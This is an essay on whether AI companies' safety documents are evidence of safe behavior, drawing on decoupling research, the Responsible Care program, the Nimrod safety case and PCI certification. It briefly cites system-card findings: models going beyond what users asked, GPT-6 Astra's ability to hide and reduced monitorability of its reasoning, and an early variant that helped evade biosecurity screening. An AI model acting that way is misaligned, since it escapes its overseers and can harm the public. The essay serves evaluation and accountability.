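# When AI safety documents stand in for evidence of safe behavior

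## What AI safety documents are and what counts as evidence

AI companies publish accounts of how they test their systems, which dangers they look for and what they do about the ones they find. A safety document is any text that a company publishes to describe or vouch for the safety of its AI. The first were summaries of a page or two, and some are now reports of more than three hundred pages. Most of the practice is still voluntary, although the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

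Outsiders usually have little besides a company's safety documents to go on, because they cannot run its internal tests and few of them see a model before its release. They may therefore treat a long, careful document as a substitute for careful behavior. Whether such a document is evidence about a system depends on the kind of document and on what the company would have published if the system had been dangerous.

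### The kinds of document

The oldest form of AI safety document still in use is the model card, a short published summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019. According to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an explainer for general readers, they intended a record of one or two pages, similar to the warning labels on food and electronics. It would list unsuitable uses and help people decide whether a model suited their purpose before they built it into anything that mattered. They also conceded that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a model released in November 2025, stays fairly close to the original idea. For instance, it describes the training data by broad category (web documents,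 code, images, audio, video).

A system card is a long report that a developer publishes with a major model, covering its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm from a capable model, such as filters, access limits and monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on June 9, 2026, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. The copy with corrections up to June 25 ends on page 317, though the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives its length as 319 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, has 80 numbered pages. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude 4, two of them on evaluations by outsiders (*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

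Newer cards include OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, and Anthropic's latest, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on November 11. The cards do not seem to be getting shorter. OpenAI's assessment of severe risks begins on page 32 of the GPT-5.6 card and on page 71 of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

Much of this length covers topics other than danger. Going by the table of contents, Anthropic devotes about 42 of its 317 pages to the severe risks in its safety framework, 12 to a separate chapter on cybersecurity, and about 119 to alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. Another 34 pages cover the model's own welfare, and 56 cover its scores on ordinary capability benchmarks.

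A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. It applies to successive models, whereas a system card covers a single release. It usually centers on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment. It reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route, and safeguards must then be in place during development as well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine contain conditions for halting deployment. Companies often revise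 these rules. Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. The current one, version 3.1 of April 17, 2026, added a lower capability tier so that assessment starts before a model reaches the critical level, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

A risk report is a company's written assessment of the risk its current models pose, given its safeguards. Anthropic issued one in February 2026, and its system cards now serve partly as amendments to the latest report. In the June card, Anthropic explains how the new model changes the earlier analysis and adds two routes by which a misaligned model might do harm, one inside other AI developers and one inside major governments.

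A safety case sets out, step by step, why the available evidence shows a system to be acceptably safe for a particular use. The writer starts with the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Critics can then challenge a specific step. Even a long list of test scores is not a safety case, because it includes no argument connecting the scores to the claim. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in its summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that a governance body inside Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case before any broad deployment.

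The public usually sees something looser than a safety case. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi observes that the companies rarely call these documents safety cases, but readers encounter them as safety cases because each has to support the claim that the company did enough testing and mitigation to justify release. A recent example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). Its main claim is that the model was acceptable for deployment. The supporting claim is that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, and the report then presents the evidence for each risk domain in turn.

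### Who relies on them, and for what

Mitchell and her colleagues wrote for customers and developers, who must decide whether to use a model and for which tasks. The readership has since widened to include journalists, who report safety disclosures as news. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) opened with GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores, its ability to hide and the fact that it had reached OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Companies that buy AI and people who invest in it get much of the same material through analysts. Patience (2026) used the system card in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an article on market impact, and highlighted a decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning.

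Lawmakers rely on the documents in another way, by requiring them in law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Officials also act on what companies tell them before publication. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and that the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners.

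Few of these readers can read everything they rely on. The reviewer who put Anthropic's June card at 319 pages, and who routinely reads such cards, said that at some point "you have to say ‘okay sure’ and skip over various things". A busy buyer or legislator will presumably skip more, and may learn mainly that the document exists, how long it is and what its summary concludes.

### When an observation counts as evidence

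An observation is evidence of safety to the extent that one would expect it more from a safe system than from an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

> likelihood ratio = P(observation | system is safe) ÷ P(observation | system is unsafe)

P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. The evidence favors safety if the ratio is above 1 and danger if it is below 1. To update on the evidence, a reader multiplies their prior odds of safety by the ratio.

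Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a system has a 50% chance of being safe. The system then passes a test that 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones pass. Safe systems are three times as likely to pass (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3), so the odds that the system is safe rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75% probability.

Now suppose the reader knows only that the company has published a system card. The company publishes one with every major model, so the probability of seeing a card is, say, 98% whether or not the system is safe. The ratio is 1, so the card's existence is not evidence of safety, and the reader should stay at 50%. Extra pages make no difference if the company would have written them either way.

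A test result inside a system card can have a ratio well above 1, but the company chooses which results to publish. Suppose that for half of all failures on the same test, the company adjusts or replaces the test until it has a pass to report. Safe systems then have a published pass 95% of the time (the 90% that passed, and half of the 10% that failed), and unsafe systems 65% of the time (30%, and half of 70%). The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and a reader who began at 50% should now reach only 59%. If the company did this for every failure, the ratio would be 1, however good the test.

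Unfavorable results in a document make the favorable ones around them somewhat more credible, because they show that the company doesn't publish only good results. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that the new models went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at low rates. It also reports that scores on its test of gory content, where higher is better, fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.585 for Luna, the cheapest of the new models. OpenAI does, then, publish failures of this kind. It is harder to say whether it would publish a failure serious enough to stop a launch, since admitting a poor score on gore does a company little harm.

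Publishing a safety document can be informative because it can commit a company to specific statements that others could show to be false. The AI Downside makes this point about OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which reports more than 5,000 hours of adversarial testing by over 400 outside experts. That claim could embarrass the company if it were false, and a company with something to hide might prefer vaguer language. A statement is therefore stronger evidence when it is specific and somebody is in a position to check it, but this adds little to the value of general assurances or of publication itself.

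Both probabilities in the formula also depend on what "safe" means. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic blocks high-risk biology and cybersecurity work in Fable 5 and lifts the relevant safeguards for vetted partners in Mythos 5. A result for one configuration may be little evidence about the other. OpenAI runs its tests for disallowed content without the product's filters, so the scores are direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about what ChatGPT users will see. A reader has to specify the system, the use and the harm before estimating a ratio.

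### The chain from behavior to document

Several steps separate what a system does from the sentence a reader sees about it. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity assessment of Gemini 3 Pro shows all of them.

| Link | Gemini 3 Pro and cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Behavior | How far the model would in fact help people attempting high-impact attacks |
| Test | Hard security challenges at the level of an experienced professional |
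| Result | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved in the first version of the test; 0 of 13 solved from end to end in the second |
| Interpretation | The model reaches the alert threshold, an early warning, but not the critical capability level |
| Decision | The model is acceptable for deployment, and safeguards stay in place |
| Document | A report with the entry "CCL not reached" (CCL being the critical capability level) |

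Every link involves a judgment that could have gone differently. The challenges stand in for real attacks, which nobody can run as an experiment. The company defines the threshold used to interpret the results, so the interpretation can change even when the model's abilities do not. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the earlier model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on one of the biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on another, yet it did not reach the threshold under the updated framework. Google DeepMind says this is because the new method estimates expected harm in the world, whereas the old one looked mainly at capability. The new method may well be an improvement, but a reader who compares only the two verdicts is comparing two rules as well as two models.

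Developers can also take precautions before the evidence shows they are needed. Samadi recounts that Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for weapons risks, but released the model with the stronger protections because it could not rule this out. The label on that release therefore records a precaution rather than a measurement of how dangerous the model was.

A safety document's summary can also misstate the document's own assessment. When Anthropic published its June card, the executive summary rated alignment risk "low", while the assessment section rated it "very low". The company corrected the summary sixteen days later, on June 25. Until then, people who read only the summary got a different verdict from those who read the assessment, though nothing about the model accounted for the difference.

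Substitution occurs when a reader treats the document at the end of this chain as if it were the behavior at the beginning. For example, a reader may see "CCL not reached" and conclude that Gemini 3 Pro cannot help an attacker, although the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and triggered the company's own early warning. Another might learn that a model has a 317-page system card and feel reassured before reading any of it. Both can happen even if the company has written nothing false.

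The chain can also carry information back to the system. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received access on October 26, 2026, and tested variants of the model with different safeguards. With the surrounding filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in only one layer of protection. The test is valuable as evidence because an unwelcome result was possible and in fact occurred.

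### Three cases that look alike from outside

A safe AI system and an unsafe one can have equally thorough documentation, with a system card, a framework behind it and a table of thresholds. Its length and the presence of the expected sections therefore don't show which system is safe. To tell them apart, a reader needs a result that the unsafe system would probably not have produced, and some reason to think the company would have reported the opposite result.

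Safe systems can have poor documentation, and a reader who distrusts polished paperwork may wrongly treat missing paperwork as a sign of danger. Poor documentation is very common. The AI Downside cites an analysis of 32,000 model cards in which only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% a section on evaluation. This does not mean that most of those models are hazardous. Developers leave sections out because they lack staff or time, because they want to keep information from competitors, or because the model is too weak for anyone to worry about. These reasons apply to safe systems as well as unsafe ones, so a thin document is usually only weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio not far below 1.

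Confidence in a model's safety can fall further when a company omits results it usually publishes. If a company has published biological test results for each of its last five models but not for the sixth, a bad result becomes one of the likelier explanations, though a change of format or a missed deadline could also explain the omission. Readers then have grounds to ask for the results. Poor documentation does not prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer still has to show that it is safe. A hospital that cannot find out how a model was tested may reasonably decline to use it without believing or claiming that it is unsafe.

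## What companies and hazardous industries show about paperwork and conduct

AI companies have published safety documents for only a few years, and outsiders rarely learn what happened inside a company while its staff wrote them. Chemical manufacturers, armed forces and large employers have produced safety policies, compliance programs and safety cases for decades, and researchers and public inquiries have compared some of this paperwork with what people did. They found that good policies can coexist with poor practice for years, often without anyone intending to deceive.

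### How policy and practice come apart

Decoupling is sociologists' term for a gap between an organization's formal policies and what its people do. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations keep adding offices, programs and procedures that have little visible effect on daily work. They argued that outsiders reward the structure itself, so an organization with the expected departments and rules gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the rules achieve anything.

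1. Outsiders demand assurance, often after an accident or because they distrust a whole industry. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that citizens and officials thought untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.
2. The organization builds something outsiders can see, such as a department, a policy, a committee or a report. It can usually copy a model that others already use, which is one reason why organizations in the same field come to look alike, a pattern that Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, follows through later research.
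3. Outsiders judge the organization by this structure, because they cannot easily observe the results.
4. Daily practice can then stay as it was. Close inspection would expose the gaps and damage the organization's standing, so managers keep inspection light and leave staff to sort out problems informally.

The third step depends on how hard the results are to judge. Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can inspect every car a manufacturer sells, and can even discredit one in court, but have no comparable way to discredit a high school graduate. When results are this hard to assess, organizations drift toward goals they can show they have met. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and pay less attention to how many they cure.

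AI companies seem to be in both positions. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, and a weak model soon loses sales. But the customer has almost no way to find out whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, or how it would act in a new situation. Decoupling is therefore probably more of a danger in a company's safety work than in the rest of its business.

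Meyer and Rowan did not regard any of this as fraud. They thought that people inside and outside such organizations rely on what they called a logic of confidence: everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith, and checking would be rude and risky. Staff who believe in the official structure may work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly. A decoupled organization can therefore do good work, but an outsider can't determine from its policies whether it does.

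The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing, which seems an obvious remedy for reliance on paperwork, can reproduce the problem. Auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors could seldom examine the work of a hospital or a university directly, so they examined the systems managers used to control it, and managers had good reason to build systems that were easy to audit. Power thought people might keep the audit separate from their real work, so that it changed nothing, or might start doing whatever left a good record.

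A company's compliance structures can even change what the law requires if judges accept them as evidence. American civil rights law forbids discrimination at work, but for a long time it gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) how employers filled the gap with equal-opportunity offices and written rules. These can exist with or without any change in hiring or pay, and adopting them without the conduct that lawmakers wanted is called symbolic compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and her colleagues analyzed about a thousand federal court opinions in discrimination cases. They found that over the decades judges had become more inclined to accept the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect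 helped write the standard that courts then applied to them, and the same could happen where AI laws build on rules the companies wrote.

American law treats a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance program. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that codes of conduct and ethics training reduce misconduct, and she noted that the features courts look for are easy to imitate. She argued that a company can therefore get legal protection from a program that is only cosmetic. This weakens deterrence, and companies spend heavily on programs that may do nothing.

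### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Researchers can measure decoupling by comparing organizations that have adopted a policy with similar ones that have not, using records that neither group can withhold. This is possible in the American chemical industry because factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary program.

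The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created its Responsible Care program in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the findings. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

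King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the program to test two opposed predictions. Optimists expected it to work even without penalties, because executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, membership spreads new values, and members teach one another better methods. Pessimists expected poor performers to join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), and members to adopt the program on paper without doing the work (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which each firm is tempted to leave the work to others because the whole industry shares the harm from a failure.

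The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and since members were large they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. They then estimated what a facility of that size and line of business would normally emit in that year, and took the difference:

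> relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and sector

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than its peers. A firm's score is the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

Dirtier firms were more likely to join, as the pessimists had predicted. So were larger firms, better-known firms and those that concentrated on chemicals. Joining did not visibly speed up improvement. King and Lenox estimated the difference between members and non-members in four ways. Members improved more slowly in all four estimates, though only two of the differences were statistically significant.

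| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Members' yearly improvement minus non-members' | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms | −0.045 | Yes |
| Within each firm over time | −0.070 | No |
| Between facilities | −0.021 | Yes |
| Within each facility over time | −0.009 | No |

The comparisons within a firm or facility control for any lasting difference between members and non-members, such as more careful reporting, but they rely only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore caution against concluding firmly that the program made members worse. They are more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

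Someone who looked only at the members' own figures might have concluded the opposite, because the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. In the firm-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have done more for non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them. They also note that their models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, and that emissions data do not measure some of what the codes cover, such as emergency planning.

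In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modern management system had since replaced the old codes and that a new security program required third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report had credited the research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The findings thus describe the program in its first years, when nobody outside a company checked its self-assessment.

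### The Nimrod safety case

Emissions data show an average over many firms. The inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 provides much more detail about a single case. With access to the people and files involved, it reconstructed how one safety document was produced and how it went wrong.

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during refueling, collected in a bay next to one of the tanks and ignited on a duct that carried hot air from the engines. The danger had existed for years, because manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a second hot duct in about 1979 and installed permanent refueling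 equipment in about 1989. The bay had no system for putting out fires.

A safety case should have caught this. Regulations of September 2002 required one for military aircraft, to identify and reduce hazards that could lead to catastrophe. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defense technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

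Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". His executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, describes failures by all three organizations:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot ducts, number H73, was among them. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained open.
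- The ministry's project team put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and signed off the work. When it later dealt with the remaining hazards itself, it rated H73 "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ also signed off the work, without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

On paper, the safety case had an expert author, a customer who accepted it and an independent adviser who agreed. Each signature would have reassured a reader who saw only the finished document, but none of them meant that the signatory had examined the fire hazard properly. The adviser's signature added nothing, because the adviser had not read the report and so could not tell whether it was sound.

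Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to search for hazards, and work on the safety case became an exercise in completing forms. A duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The ministry was then in the middle of years of cuts and reorganization, and *The Nimrod Review* recounts that its logistics branch was concentrating on reducing costs by 20%. Haddon-Cave still rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He attributed the failure to structure, culture and procedure, not to indifference.

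BAE Systems first told reporters that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ promised to learn from the findings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE Systems then accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologized "unreservedly" in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), dated the day after the review was published. The defense secretary also apologized, in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009). By December the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, which Haddon-Cave noted with approval in a short public statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009).

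In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen common shortcomings of military safety cases and said they had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Some safety cases were far too long, partly to justify the consultants' invoices and partly for what he called the "thud factor". Many gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether the right process had been followed rather than whether the argument was sound. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar criticisms, including a former railway inspector's complaint that audits "chase paper trails" when they should look at what happens on the ground.

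Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in the same speech, and he believed that a competent one would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss of XV230. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and he proposed the name "Risk Case" so that writers would stop assuming safety from the outset. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry has since reviewed and rejected risk cases.

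Feakins and his co-authors, who come from safety engineering, think that safety cases for AI could have the same problem. In aerospace, the argument for safety starts with the design and continues until the aircraft leaves service, and flight tests are only one part of it. Much of the AI literature, they argue, concentrates on release and on showing that testers found no dangerous behavior. They acknowledge that this work is rigorous and that the researchers do not set out to produce confirmatory documents. But they worry that an argument written at the end of development, when the company already wants to release the model, comes too late to influence the choices that made the model safe or unsafe.

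### Plans and checks that could not reveal a problem

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that describe a capacity nobody has. They cover disasters so large or so rare that the planners have no relevant experience, and their main effect is to persuade the public, and often the planners themselves, that experts have the danger under control.

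One of Clarke's examples is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the tanker terminal there, had an approved contingency plan that covered very large spills and promised equipment on the scene within about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989 and spilled some 11 million gallons, the response barge was out of service and took more than twelve hours to arrive. Crews recovered only a small part of the oil. A better-prepared company would have responded sooner, but Clarke also criticizes the plan itself. Nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill of that size in open water, so the plan's promise had no precedent, and the regulators who approved it had nothing to compare it with.

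Safety work other than plans can also reassure people without good reason. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They find examples in past accidents and in everyday safety work. In the extreme case, a review would end in approval whether or not the system was safe, so the approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case comes close to this.

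Such activities can do harm as well as waste effort. A project team with a signed review of a hazard has less reason to examine it than a team that knows nobody has checked. Haddon-Cave similarly argued that military safety cases had become dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security.

### When commitments do change conduct

Many organizations do what their policies say, and research has identified conditions that make this more likely. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones improved their compliance after committing to self-regulation. Facilities followed through more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor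 compliance history followed through significantly less often. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

Their result about threats seems to conflict with King's observation, in his article for the Tuck School of Business, that effective programs rely on the threat of government regulation or on pressure from campaigners. Both can be true, because a company that signs up to escape a particular penalty gets most of what it wanted by signing, whereas steady outside scrutiny gives it a continuing reason to keep its word.

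The American nuclear industry shows how scrutiny can strengthen self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Like Responsible Care, it was a form of industry self-regulation, but it had far fewer members, they competed less, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave that regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox warn against drawing general conclusions from so few cases, but the contrast fits their view that self-regulation needs penalties and informed outsiders to judge when a company deserves one.

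Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), argue more hopefully that a gap between a company's words and its actions is not always hypocrisy. A company that announces an ideal in public gives its employees, customers and critics a standard to hold it to, and it may gradually have to meet that standard. Meyer and Rowan had similarly noticed that an organization that promises reform also admits that its present arrangements are inadequate.

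Responsible Care offers some support for this. The association had said publicly that its members would keep improving. Researchers compared that statement with the emissions records, and the program later added outside verification. But those records existed only because the law required them, and without them critics would have had little evidence for holding the members to their promise.

### What a reader may infer from a policy

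The existence of a safety policy is evidence that someone at the company knows outsiders care about the risk, and that someone has had to put an answer in writing. The policy also provides a text to compare with the company's conduct. Its existence doesn't show whether staff follow it, and adoption can even be a slightly bad sign. Firms in Responsible Care polluted more on average, for their size and sector, than firms outside it, perhaps because companies with more to fear from critics have more to gain from joining.

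Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of companies that take a risk seriously publish a policy on it, and so do 80% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a reader who thought a company 50% likely to be serious should move to 53% after seeing its policy. Now suppose that the company has also delayed a profitable release because the policy required it, and that among companies with policies, 30% of the serious ones and 5% of the others do this. The delay has a likelihood ratio of 6 and brings the reader to about 87%, so it accounts for nearly all of the increase.

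A policy therefore deserves more weight once the company has visibly given something up to follow it, and more still if it specifies a result. OpenAI requires "sufficient" safeguards before it releases High-capability models, but the company decides what is sufficient, much as chemical firms decided how much waste reduction was enough. The company's record also matters, since facilities with a history of poor compliance were the least likely to keep their commitments. It also matters whether an outsider can measure the outcome. AI is worse off in this respect than the chemical industry was in 1990, because there is no public register of dangerous model behavior comparable to the one for toxic emissions.

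Readers can also try to check whether the people who do the work use the document. None of the air crew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed. A buyer or an official who meets an AI company's engineers can ask which decision in the last release changed because of the safety framework, and who made it.

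## What a security certificate says about security

Customers of a bank, web shop or software supplier cannot inspect its computers, so they often rely on a certificate. Security certification is older than AI safety reporting. It is also easier to test, because a researcher can build a system with known flaws, apply for a certificate and see whether the system gets one.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier used the term "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. One of his examples is the National Guard soldiers who carried unloaded guns in American airports after the September 11 attacks. Schneier has also defended security theater when people are more afraid of a danger than they need to be. Security theater is harder to defend in a certificate, because people use certificates to decide whom to trust with their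 data.

### How a company gets certified

Three schemes come up often. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to every business that handles payment cards. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion of the controls a service company uses to protect customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an outside body certifies that a company's management system meets it. AI companies often show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, but these cover how the company protects data and computers, not how its models behave.

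The procedures differ in detail but share four steps, and a company can get through each one without becoming more secure. The weaknesses below come from *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), which examined version 3.2 of the card standard and two other standards.

| Step | What happens | How a company can pass without better security |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company settles which systems the assessment covers | The card standard covered only the part of the network that held card data, so neighboring systems could stay unprotected |
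| Controls | The company lists its protective measures against the standard | Two clauses called for extra checks only where a company had installed a certain control, so it was safer to leave the control out |
| Inspection | An assessor examines a sample of systems and records | Assessors looked for wrongly stored card numbers on a sample of machines, although software could search all of them |
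| Report | The assessor issues a certificate or an opinion | Staff can put things in order for the inspection and neglect them until the next one |

One card assessor told the researchers that companies typically assign one or two people to work full-time on overdue repairs for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The inspection then shows how secure a company can be when it expects to be inspected.

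Most shops never get an on-site audit. According to Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, only merchants with more than a million card transactions a year may need one. The rest fill in a questionnaire and pass a remote scan, in which a commercial service probes their website for flaws. The researchers found that a scanner could automatically verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire. For the other 309, a bank mostly has to rely on what the shop reports.

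### A shop with planted flaws

To test the scans, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 flaws and put it on the internet for short periods, without real customers. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of the flaws, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before certification. The team ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the industry's approved list. They fixed only the flaws each company required them to fix, then had the shop rescanned until it passed.

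| Scanner | On the approved list? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (shared system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All seven flaws that the strictest scanner left were on the must-fix list. Two were login pages open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Flaws of this kind are hard to detect from outside. None of the six scanners found either page, though the shop's logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scan. Of four general-purpose website scanners, one found one of the two pages and the other three found neither.

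Technical difficulty does not excuse the other failures. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the industry's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two required a repair. The most expensive service, at $2,995 a year, used the same scanning system as one that cost $495, so the higher price did not buy a stricter scan. Even the weakest scanner required three repairs, so its certificate had a little value.

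The researchers then ran 17 unobtrusive checks on 1,203 real shops and found at least one must-fix flaw on 86% of them. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the team could not confirm that the shops had passed a scan, though it assumed most had because banks require one. The most common must-fix flaw, found on 63% of the shops, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which would take an attacker some effort to exploit. More alarmingly, 14% accepted sensitive information over an unencrypted connection.

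The PCI Security Standards Council, which runs the scheme, told the team that it constantly updates its own test sites so that scanning companies cannot tailor their scanners to them. It said it also warns or removes companies after complaints. It agreed that some flaws are hard to find without disrupting a working website.

### What full compliance leaves open

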